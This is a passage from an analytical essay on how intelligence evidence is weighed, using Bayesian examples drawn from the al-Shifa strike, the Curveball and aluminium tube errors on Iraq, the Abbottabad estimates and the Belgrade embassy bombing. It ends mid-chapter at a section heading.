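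Reporters soon found the ruins full of medicine. An intelligence official had told the press that there was no evidence of commercial products from the factory, a claim that Zill traces to an internet search. Al-Shifa was reportedly the largest drug factory in Khartoum and supplied more than half of Sudan's medicines. This did not clear the factory, since a plant that makes malaria pills can also make weapons chemicals in another room, so the case against it depended on the soil sample.

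### Where the soil came from

In April 2000, after the CIA had punished staff for the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Clinton asked whether the agency had picked the wrong target in Sudan as well. Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism chief, and McCarthy, the official who had urged caution in 1998, drafted a secret answer for Berger to send him, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000). The declassified text places the EMPTA "at the site" in one passage and "adjacent to Shifa" in another. Mabrey reported in *Sudan Plant* that intelligence officials had said in the week after the strike that the soil came from the factory's "vicinity". Other accounts put the sampling spot outside the front gate or across the road.

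A few metres' difference in where the sample was taken can greatly affect how strongly it implicates the factory. EMPTA from a drain inside the factory would almost certainly have come from the factory, but EMPTA found beside a public road might have come from a neighbouring building or a passing lorry.

Even a perfect test shows only that the compound was in that soil. To conclude that al-Shifa was a weapons factory, analysts must also conclude that the compound came out of the plant, that somebody made it there instead of storing it or moving it through, and that it was meant for VX. To justify the strike as a blow against al-Qaeda, they must also conclude that bin Laden would have received some of the VX. Officials skipped several of these steps in public. The day after the strike, Berger said he had no doubt that the factory was producing chemicals for nerve gas. He later told the television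 programme Frontline only that it was "associated with chemical weapons". Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wrote that the intelligence did not show what part, if any, al-Shifa had played in a VX programme.

### The collector and the chain of custody

A *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who has held a sample, when they held it and how they sealed it. It lets an outsider check that the soil tested in the laboratory is the soil taken from the ground, and that nobody added anything to it on the way. The government has published no such record for al-Shifa.

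Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in 2001. They admitted that a lone operative with a bag of soil would struggle to prove that nobody had tampered with it, but argued that spies cannot work to the standards of a court. They are right that a spy in Khartoum cannot keep a witnessed record of who handled a sample, but that does not make tampering any less likely. Analysts still have to allow for it when they estimate how often such a sample would mislead them.

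The soil sample's reliability also depends on the collector's motives and methods. According to later, second-hand accounts, he was a Tunisian with links to Sudanese rebels, and the CIA had caught him lying. The rebels would have welcomed an American attack on the Sudanese government. Even an honest collector could have carried traces from one suspicious site to the next on his shoes or tools.

### Breakdown and innocent sources

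EMPTA does not last long in soil. Water turns it into a related compound, EMPA, which lasts much longer. A European laboratory working for the factory's owner added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and measured how much it could recover. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi 1999) reports that a considerable amount had gone after one day and less than 2 per cent was left after five.

The CIA's laboratory reportedly analysed its sample about a month after the collector took it. If the breakdown had continued at the same rate for thirty days, less than one part in ten billion of the original EMPTA would have remained. Yet Benjamin and Simon describe the level as high. The collector may have slowed the breakdown by keeping the soil dry, sealed or frozen, or the soil may have held an enormous amount of EMPTA to begin with. Otherwise, the laboratory may have made a mistake. Reporting EMPA as well would have made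 the finding much more convincing, but officials publicly mentioned only EMPTA.

There was also a dispute about whether EMPTA could have an innocent source. The CIA said that it had no commercial use and that only VX production, not an accident, could explain the quantity in the soil. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported that experts disagreed. One of them, a spokesperson for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban on such weapons, said that the compound had legitimate uses. Pillar thought that other reasons for its presence were conceivable, but that none was plausible at that place in Sudan.

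Pillar's version is the relevant one for al-Shifa, because a use limited to a few research laboratories elsewhere would hardly explain EMPTA on a Khartoum street. But his version does not rule out a mistaken identification. Experts told Zill that EMPTA can be confused with less harmful chemicals, one of which might well be present in a factory or a field.

### How much a single positive test proves

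All these possibilities contribute to the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often the whole process, from collecting the sample to reporting the result, gives a positive result at a harmless site. Nobody has published that rate for the al-Shifa test, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose that 5 per cent of comparable suspected sites are real, that the process detects 80 per cent of the real ones, and that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 sites, 100 are real and 1,900 are harmless. The process flags 80 of the real sites and 95 of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged site is real is therefore:

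80 ÷ (80 + 95) = 0.46

Although the process makes few mistakes, a site that tests positive is still slightly more likely to be harmless. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the process flags only 19 harmless sites, and the chance rises to 81 per cent:

80 ÷ (80 + 19) = 0.81

A leader needs to know whether the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent or 1 per cent, which is very hard to establish. Even if a laboratory misreads only one sample in a thousand, the overall rate could still be about 4 per cent if collectors bring back contaminated or planted soil one time in twenty-five. To measure the overall rate, analysts would have to send the same collectors to ordinary factories and have the laboratory test their samples without knowing where they came from. Twenty clean results in a row would still be compatible with a rate as high as 14 per cent. Analysts would need about 300 in a row to be 95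 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent.

Pillar writes that the CIA also took samples at other suspicious sites in Sudan and found no EMPTA in them. This makes it less likely that the laboratory was mistaking some common Sudanese chemical for EMPTA. But the more sites an agency samples, the more likely it is to get a false positive. If it samples ten harmless sites using a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will test positive. Officials who see only the positive result may think the agency had singled out that site from the start.

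### A second test

A second positive result helps most if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. In the illustration, the first positive result raises the probability from 5 to 46 per cent. A second, from a process with the same error rates but independent errors, would raise it to 93 per cent.

Suppose the same man goes back to the same spot and his second sample goes to the same laboratory. If the first result was a false alarm because he planted the compound or the laboratory confused EMPTA with something else in the soil, the same thing will probably happen again. Say a second positive is 90 per cent likely if the site is real and 60 per cent likely if the first result was a false alarm. The second positive has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability that the site is real from 46 to 56 per cent.

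The best check on a soil sample depends on which error analysts fear. Having a different person collect a new sample guards against planted evidence. Sending half of the original soil to a second laboratory guards against an error in the first test, but would not reveal tampering. Neither check would show whether EMPTA in the soil came from the factory or the building next door, so analysts would also need a sample from the factory's own drains.

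The CIA had some of these options. Benjamin and Simon do not dispute that only one laboratory tested the sample. If the reported dates are right, the result was available about two and a half weeks before the embassy bombings, which was enough time to divide any remaining soil. Getting more soil would have been harder, because the United States had closed its embassy and CIA station in Khartoum, and a repeat visit might have exposed the collector. After the bombings on 7 August, officials felt they had little time, although the factory could not be moved and they had no report of an imminent shipment from it.

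Secrecy mattered less after the strike, because the collector could no longer gather samples at al-Shifa and the world knew about the one already taken. Sudan invited the United Nations to inspect the ruins. In September, Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton to support an inspection of the ruins and other suspected sites in the country. Human Rights Watch later recorded that the United States rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and would not let an independent laboratory analyse the sample. Officials said that disclosure would endanger the collector and teach other governments how to protect their plants. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the collector's name and methods secret, but it hardly explains refusing to let trusted outside chemists examine the soil in confidence.

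### The owner's samples

Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi businessman who had bought al-Shifa earlier in 1998 and wanted compensation, paid for his own tests. Thomas Tullius, the head of the chemistry department at Boston University, designed and supervised the work. In late October a team took 13 samples from the grounds and the wrecked buildings, including places that debris had partly sheltered from the rain. It also found an intact septic tank, which Tullius regarded as a record of what had gone down the factory's drains. *Experts Find No Arms Chemicals at Bombed Sudan Plant* (Risen and Johnston, 1999) reports that the laboratory found neither EMPTA nor EMPA in any sample.

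The absence of EMPA matters more than the absence of EMPTA, which means little after two months. Tullius said that EMPA stays detectable for weeks or months, and Rouhi reports evidence that it may last for years. British scientists had found a very similar breakdown product of sarin, another nerve agent, in soil from a Kurdish village in northern Iraq four years after a chemical attack there.

In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin pointed out that the factory's owner had commissioned the tests, that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before the tests, and that Tullius had neither visited Sudan nor published his findings. These are fair criticisms, and several also apply to the CIA, which had an interest in the result and published nothing either. Water explains clean soil in a courtyard better than it explains a clean septic tank,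 though a secret production line might not have drained into that tank.

How much these negative results matter depends on what al-Shifa was supposed to have done. If it had made EMPTA in quantity, Tullius's samples might have had a 90 per cent chance of showing it, and negative results would cut the illustrative probability from 46 per cent to 8. If somebody had only kept a few sealed drums there, that chance might have been 10 per cent, and the probability would fall only to 43. The tests are quite strong evidence against Berger's original claim that the factory was producing the chemical, but weak evidence against his later claim that it had some association with chemical weapons.

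### Evidence that depended on the sample

Clinton's officials never claimed to rely on the soil alone. They said it fitted with the factory's place in the Military Industrial Corporation, which oversaw Sudan's chemical weapons work and had received money from bin Laden. The first page of the April 2000 memorandum lists the sample and the tie to the corporation as separate reasons for the strike.

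Clarke and McCarthy later explain that analysts had inferred the tie between al-Shifa and the corporation from the soil sample, the corporation's work on chemical weapons and bin Laden's links with the corporation. The analysts reasoned roughly that the soil showed al-Shifa was involved in chemical weapons, and the corporation ran Sudan's chemical weapons programme, so al-Shifa was part of the corporation. The tie therefore could not confirm the sample, because without the sample there was little reason to believe in the tie. The corporation's other activities would have been the same whether al-Shifa was a weapons plant or an ordinary drug factory.

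This kind of double counting is called *circular corroboration*, and it can make a weak case look strong. Suppose the soil sample has raised the probability to 46 per cent, and an analyst then treats the tie as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so that the probability appears to rise to 77 per cent. If the tie rests only on the soil sample, its true ratio is 1, and the probability is still 46 per cent.

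Senior State Department officials thought they had independently received much the same assessment of al-Shifa as Clarke's staff, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on a single report.

Some of the evidence connecting bin Laden himself to the factory came from sources other than the soil sample. A money manager who had defected from his organisation said that bin Laden had invested in al-Shifa, and another source said that bin Laden owned it. The factory's general manager lived in a Khartoum house that had once been bin Laden's. The two sources' claims deserve some weight, though neither shows what the factory made. The house is much weaker evidence, because the manager could have lived there without acting for bin Laden.

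Clarke and McCarthy also admit that officials did not know at the time of the bombing that Idris owned the factory. Sources later described him as a front man for bin Laden and a member of al-Qaeda's council, although a few denied any link. Even if those reports are true, they cannot have been a reason for the strike. Marshall (1999) wrote in *US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'* that Kroll Associates, an investigation firm working for Idris's lawyers, found no evidence of contact between Idris and bin Laden. Kroll did find that Idris dealt with the Military Industrial Corporation through his other businesses. But the corporation was involved in so much of the Sudanese economy that many innocent businessmen probably dealt with it too.

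### The case for the strike

In an October 1998 article, which The Washington Times (2005) later reprinted, Berger argued that leaving al-Shifa alone would have been "the height of irresponsibility". Bin Laden had just killed hundreds of people, and he was looking for chemical weapons. Berger told the 9/11 Commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. John Gannon, who then chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, said in a November 1998 speech that the soil evidence was solid and fitted a pattern analysts had already been piecing together.

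On this view a prior of 5 per cent is much too low. Al-Shifa was in a country whose government had sheltered bin Laden and, according to American intelligence, had tested poisons with him. The link to Iraq is perhaps the strongest part of the case. Iraq had admitted planning to make VX from EMPTA, and the United States knew of no other country that had tried that process. Clarke and McCarthy say there was ample evidence that Iraqi chemical weapons specialists were working in Khartoum at the time, and that managers from al-Shifa had met officials from the Iraqi VX programme. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a laboratory had identified the Iraqi ingredient by mistake, unless it was testing only for a short list of nerve-agent ingredients. With a prior of 30 per cent, the same positive test gives a probability of 87 per cent.

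Most of this evidence concerns Sudan and bin Laden, and only some concerns al-Shifa. The factory also had an ordinary reason to deal with Iraqis, because it had a contract to supply them with veterinary drugs under a UN programme, though it never delivered them. UN weapons inspectors suspected that Iraq had moved some chemical weapons work to Sudan, but the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that they were interested in a smaller and more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. If analysts were certain that the city had one secret plant, and ten sites were equally likely to be it, the prior for each would be 10 per cent, and a positive test would raise it to 64 per cent.

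Jamal al-Fadl's testimony presents the same problem. Al-Fadl was an early member of al-Qaeda who defected in 1996 and testified at the embassy bombers' trial in 2001. He said that in 1993 or early 1994 he went with one of bin Laden's lieutenants to a building in Hilat Koko, a district of Khartoum, and that the man told him al-Qaeda was helping Sudan's rulers make chemical weapons there. He was repeating what others had said, but he had been an insider, and his account supports the government's claim that bin Laden and Sudan were working on such weapons together.

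Hilat Koko is a few miles from al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon acknowledge that, given al-Fadl's testimony, the United States may have hit the wrong place, but they think both sites were most likely involved, with one perhaps making EMPTA and the other storing or finishing it. This is possible, but al-Fadl did not mention al-Shifa in the testimony they quote, and their main reason for thinking it was involved is the soil sample.

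Eric Reeves, a critic of the Sudanese government who also thought the strike indefensible, complained in the same exchange of letters that Benjamin and Simon had never asked how good the evidence ought to have been. Benjamin replied that the danger to American lives had been decisive, and that Clinton could not wait for courtroom evidence that might never come. But Reeves had asked only for compelling evidence that the government could show to the world, which is a lower standard. The danger Benjamin described is a reason to act on a lower probability, but it does not make the sample more reliable.

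Clarke and McCarthy called the intelligence incomplete but persuasive, and the 9/11 Commission notes that on balance they thought the CIA's claim valid. When the commission interviewed Clinton, Berger and Clarke in late 2003 and 2004, they still insisted that they had been right and cited the soil sample. The commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's claim. It remains unclear whether the soil contained EMPTA and, if it did, how the compound got there. Publishing the laboratory's data would answer part of this by showing how much EMPTA the chemists measured and whether they also found EMPA.

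## How weak reports and disagreeing estimates are combined

The case against al-Shifa consisted of one physical sample and some weaker reports that depended on it. Analysts often have no sample, only reports that nobody would act on individually, such as a defector's story, an odd purchase and some lorries at a depot. Together, such reports can amount to a strong case, or they can all stem from a single mistake that reached the agency by several routes.

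### Three reports

Suppose that one in ten comparable sites is a weapons site, so the prior odds are 1:9. An informant says that this site is one of them. Informants like him would say so about 60 per cent of real sites and 20 per cent of harmless ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. His report raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. Then two more informants, just as reliable, say the same. If the three are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

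1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

The odds are now 3:1, or 75 per cent. No single report made the suspicion even half likely, but together they make it probable.

Now suppose the two later informants only heard the story from the first. They would repeat it whether it was true or false, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability is still 25 per cent.

Informants' reports may not be independent even if the informants have never met. They may all want asylum and know what their questioners hope to hear, or they may all have picked up the same rumour. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rumour is going round, in which case all three informants repeat it. If there is no rumour, nobody accuses a harmless site, and each informant has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a real one. Each report taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the chance that all three informants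 report the site is 30 per cent if it is real (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³) and 20 per cent if it is harmless. The ratio for the three reports together is therefore only 1.5, and the probability that the site is real is 14 per cent. In this example, three matching reports are weaker evidence than one report when nobody has asked the other informants, because a rumour would make all three agree.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

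In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly assessed Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found no revived nuclear programme, no stocks of biological agent and no substantial chemical stocks. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of its 2005 report to President Bush, traces each mistaken judgement to its evidence.

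Most of the evidence on biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological factories on wheels to evade UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven units, said that three had begun production, and named six locations. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they passed on what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

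If analysts treated 100 reports as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio would be almost 14,000, enough to raise a 10 per cent probability to near-certainty. Nobody did this calculation, but the commission found that the President's Daily Brief could have a similar effect, because repeated articles on one subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

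In the estimate, the agencies cited multiple sources for the claim about mobile laboratories. Besides Curveball there were three, each of whom had supplied one report. One was an exile whom the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group, had brought to the Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another informant took back his story in October 2003. After that, only one report, of fermenters on lorries and railway wagons, still supported Curveball's account.

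Checking Curveball himself would have helped more than any of these. The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to decide whether he was credible, an attitude the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called a "serious lapse" in its July 2004 report. The analysts found his account detailed and technically sound, which showed that he knew some engineering. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, it already had travel records showing that he was abroad in 1998, at the time of a laboratory accident he claimed to have witnessed. It concluded that he had made up his reports and suspected he did so to win asylum.

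Other governments also believed that Iraq had such weapons, but their agreement rested partly on the same source, since at least one other foreign service was receiving Curveball's reports. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that reports from a foreign service about Iraqi production of biological agents were seriously flawed.

Even the idea of mobile laboratories may have had a single origin. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) describes a theory by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg that the UN inspector Scott Ritter mentioned his own suspicion of such laboratories to the head of the Iraqi National Congress in 1998. If so, the exile's report may have repeated Ritter's guess. This is speculation, and the CIA found no sign that the Congress had coached Curveball.

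Curveball also affected the judgement on chemical weapons, although he was not the main source for it. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had only a small chemical weapons programme. Then Curveball's reports persuaded them that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, and they reasoned that it was probably hiding chemical ones too. A leader who read about both programmes would naturally see two separate reasons for alarm, although much of the confidence in the chemical judgement came from the biological one.

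### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq began trying to import in 2001. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

How well the tubes suited centrifuges or rockets mattered more than whether they could be made to work in a centrifuge. Everyone accepted that they could, and many analysts took this as support for the CIA's view. The Energy Department thought them too narrow and too thick-walled for a good centrifuge, but they had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as the rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. If a rocket-maker would nearly always order that size, and a centrifuge-maker would do so one time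 in twenty, the match favours rockets by about twenty to one.

The CIA was reassured when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. Experts' opinions carry weight because of what the experts know, so this one should have added almost nothing to the case for centrifuges. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

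Counting agencies would have made the CIA's view look even stronger. When the agencies met to settle the text, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images both sided with the CIA, although neither specialises in centrifuges.

The Energy Department nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other suspicious purchases and on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, to which the other agencies gave little weight. So the agencies reached the same conclusion while doubting one another's evidence. Someone told only that nearly all of them agreed would have thought that several good pieces of evidence supported the conclusion.

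The Niger story closely resembles the invented example. The CIA had three reports from one foreign service and later concluded that they were based on forged documents. The IAEA recognised the forgery at once when it received copies of the documents. One document dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

### Reading everything one way

For chemical weapons, the agencies relied on satellite images. In the spring of 2002 analysts began to see more tanker lorries of a distinctive type that Iraq had once used when moving chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons again and, because there were so many shipments, that it must have resumed production. But the United States had just begun photographing the depots much more often, which may explain at least part of the increase. Dozens of sightings are not independent evidence of growing activity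 if taking more photographs would have produced them anyway. After the war, analysts concluded that the traffic at one of the most suspicious sites had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

Evidence against the programmes had little effect. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that Curveball's lorries supposedly took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. UN inspectors (UNSCOM) had searched Iraq until 1998, and the CIA wrote in a memorandum about the mobile laboratories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

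The memorandum confuses evidence that any laboratories are well hidden with evidence that they exist. A failed search makes it more likely that any laboratories are well hidden, but at least a little less likely that there are any, as with the failure to find a reprocessing plant in Syria. Similarly, the "cover story" that the tubes were for rockets cannot favour centrifuges, because a government buying rocket tubes would say this and one buying centrifuge tubes probably would too.

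The analysts had good reason to distrust Iraq. It had hidden a large nuclear programme from them before 1991 and did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. The commission accepted that they were right to start by suspecting that Iraq was still hiding something, but criticised them for letting that suspicion harden until they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have changed their minds. The Senate committee called the result "group think". The analysts saw each purchase, lorry and denial as sinister because they already believed in the programmes, so even a long list of such signs did little to confirm that belief.

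### Powell's speech and the inspectors

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council. He held up a vial of powder to show how little of a biological agent could kill thousands of people. The National Security Archive notes that both official American inquiries traced his claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. Powell also showed drawings of the mobile laboratories and described four informants who had reported on them. These were Curveball and the three who supposedly corroborated him. One of the three was the exile whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator, but nobody had told Powell this.

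Publishing evidence ought to test it, because outsiders may know things the agencies do not. But the Council knew only how many informants Powell cited, and could not find out whether they were independent or even what they had said. German officials later told Drogin and Goetz, reporting for the Los Angeles Times, that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, whereas Powell had presented him as an eyewitness to production.

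The drawings were no better as evidence, because they illustrated Curveball's own story. One reason CIA officials gave for believing him was that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg concluded that nobody had built a replica and that only the drawings existed.

Powell was more open about the tubes. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about them but argued that Iraq wanted the tubes made far more precisely than comparable American rockets required. The Army's analysts had called the precision excessive without knowing what American rockets required.

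Outsiders did better when they could examine the evidence for themselves. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger documents were not authentic. His inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, said his teams had seen no sign of banned activity in the mobile food-testing laboratories and workshops they had found. They had also found missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, and Iraq was destroying them under the teams' supervision. Blix still could not account for all of Iraq's old chemical and biological material, and he asked for more months of inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

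### Averaging the Abbottabad estimates

Some of the disagreement in 2002 came from analysts who had not looked up the facts. Honest analysts who know the same facts can also disagree, as they did in 2011 about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines the estimates that reached President Obama. The team leader said 95 per cent, Morell said 60, most people said about 80, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about even. After the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview, part of which WUSF (2014) later broadcast.

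The researchers argue that a leader choosing whether to act today can always reduce such a range to one number. They imagine two urns that can't be told apart, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent. Anyone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting red. Someone who bets as if the chance were lower is treating the 40 per cent urn as the more likely pick, without any reason to. If the higher figure seems twice as credible, it gets twice the weight, and the average is about 67 per cent.

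By this method, estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average 69. The result depends on the weights, which are partly a matter of taste. The simple average gives the 80 per cent estimate no more weight than the others, although most people favoured it. If five people said 80 and one person gave each of the other figures, the average would be 74. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also discount the lowest estimate, because it came from a red team ordered to be sceptical. Without it, the simple average is 78. Some people thought the team leader, who gave the 95 per cent estimate, was too attached to the case. Leaving out that estimate as well gives an average of 70. All these averages are well above 50.

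"Fifty-fifty" is a strong claim, even when it is meant as a neutral way of admitting that nobody knows. Before the CIA followed bin Laden's suspected courier, the chance that bin Laden was in any particular house in Pakistan was tiny. Analysts needed a great deal of evidence to raise it to 50 per cent, and somewhat more to reach 69. Rounding 69 down to 50 discards evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If a raid were worthwhile only above 60 per cent, the rounding would reverse the decision.

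Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that people often default to 50/50 on complicated questions, and they cite research finding that intelligence forecasts of 50 per cent were especially inaccurate. They also suggest that Obama may have leaned towards the low estimates out of caution. Caution should affect the judgement of how bad a failed raid would be, and a leader who also lowers the probability because of it counts the same worry twice.

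Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks this takes Obama too literally. He reads Obama as recognising that he had to decide without knowing who was in the compound, not as giving a probability. That may well be what Obama meant, and he did order the raid. But a leader is in that position whether the probability is 20 per cent or 80, and would presumably want to treat the two cases differently.

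### When an average misleads

Averaging estimates suits analysts who have read the same evidence differently, but it can be badly wrong when they have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year at 5 per cent. One learns that the country is secretly importing huge quantities of arms, and goes up to 30 per cent. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises, and goes up to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but each would presumably go higher on learning what the other knows. If the two discoveries are independent, their likelihood ratios are about 8.1 and 12.7, and Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 84 per cent.

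Whoever combines estimates therefore has to find out why they differ first. Analysts who have seen different evidence should share it and estimate again. If one of them has a fact wrong, as the Army's rocket analysts did, the others should correct it. Averaging the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminum tubes with the Energy Department's would have kept half of the mistake. Averaging is useful for the disagreement that remains, such as disagreement due to Morell's wariness after Iraq.

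Friedman and Zeckhauser say that the width of a range should make no difference to a choice between acting today and not acting. If nothing favours any part of the range, "50 to 70 per cent" and "20 to 100 per cent" both mean 60 per cent. But if the leader can also wait, it matters how far new information could move the estimate. If analysts are at 70 per cent, have exhausted their sources and expect to be between 60 and 80 per cent in a month's time, waiting would gain little. There is a good reason to wait if today's estimate is still 70 per cent but they have a 35 per cent chance of confirming the suspicion within the month, a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing.

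A wide spread among analysts' estimates may be a sign that waiting for more evidence would help, but it isn't a reliable one. Finding the drawings can settle a disagreement about a rocket's dimensions, but analysts may never agree if they differ because some are more cautious than others.

The source of the doubt also matters when a government is considering several sites at once. Suppose it gives each of six suspected sites a 70 per cent chance of being real. If the doubts about them are independent, about four are probably real, and the chance that all six are harmless is less than one in a thousand. If the whole case comes from one informant like Curveball, who is either telling the truth about all six or inventing them all, a government that bombs all six has a 30 per cent chance of hitting only harmless sites. If a briefer reports 70 per cent for each site without mentioning the shared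 informant, the government can't tell that it faces this larger risk.

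## How doubts are lost between analysts and decision-makers

A briefer who gives six sites a 70 per cent chance each may not mention that the estimates all rely on one informant, because nobody told him. Powell was in much the same position at the United Nations in 2003, when he relied on an exile whom American intelligence had already declared a fabricator. Usually nobody has lied to the leader. An assessment goes from analysts to editors, planners, reviewers and commanders before anybody acts on it, and a doubt can be dropped at any handover. If five people each pass it on nine times out of ten, it has a 59 per cent chance of reaching the decision-maker.

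A doubt can disappear in several ways:

- *Summaries.* Somebody shortens the assessment and leaves out a dissent, or the shaky method behind a precise figure.
- *Unconnected databases.* An analyst records a doubt in a system that the people planning the strike do not use.
- *Compartments.* Officials limit who may see a plan, and so keep out the person who would have spotted the mistake.
- *Stale records.* An entry that was correct when somebody made it stays in the file after the site has changed.
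- *Pressure for speed.* Staff with too little time skip the checks that would have revealed the problem.

Two American bombings show all of these, one of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and one of a primary school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Neither building was a suspected weapons site. The United States was at war both times, and its officers thought they knew what they were hitting. But a report on a suspected weapons factory passes through many of the same kinds of office. Before the Belgrade strike, and reportedly before the Minab strike, someone in the American government had information that could have prevented it.

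### How the CIA mislocated its target

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to stop its repression in Kosovo. In March the CIA began to consider targeting the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. It was the only target the agency picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The CIA normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and did not put together target coordinates by itself. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that the agency had no guidelines for officers doing such work (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

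The agency had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps it consulted showed the directorate. An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position from street numbers. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the American diplomat's explanation to the Chinese government, describes the method. The officer marked three buildings whose addresses he knew, including the Hyatt hotel, about a mile to the east. He drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the numbers there ran as they did on the neighbouring streets. The numbering was different, and the building he chose was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

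Soldiers use this technique to find roughly where something is, and it is not precise enough to reliably distinguish one office block from the next. The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. His estimate was passed on as a coordinate, and the package that went to the military contained no warning about the location. In his testimony as deputy secretary of defence, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) said that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had shown the method.

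### Why the databases raised no alarm

Reviewers checked for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. But American databases still listed the Chinese embassy at an address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the Belgrade phone book. A 1997 intelligence report gave the right address, but nobody had copied it into the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so foreign embassies got little attention.

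The military also kept a list of places it must not hit. Pickering admitted that its compilers had not built it independently of the target database, so the old address was in both. Reviewers at the American command in Europe then compared the coordinates in the package with those that a mapping analyst had entered in the database. The coordinates would have matched whether the building was the directorate or the embassy, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1, however many offices repeated it. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals, but that was weak evidence, because these are hard to see from above.

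Several American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody planning the strike consulted them because nobody was thinking about an embassy. Pickering also says that the package was mistakenly not examined further outside the Defense Department, so diplomats who had served in Belgrade had no chance to recognise the building. This had the same effect as restricting the package to a secrecy compartment, but required no secrecy rule.

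### One officer's doubts

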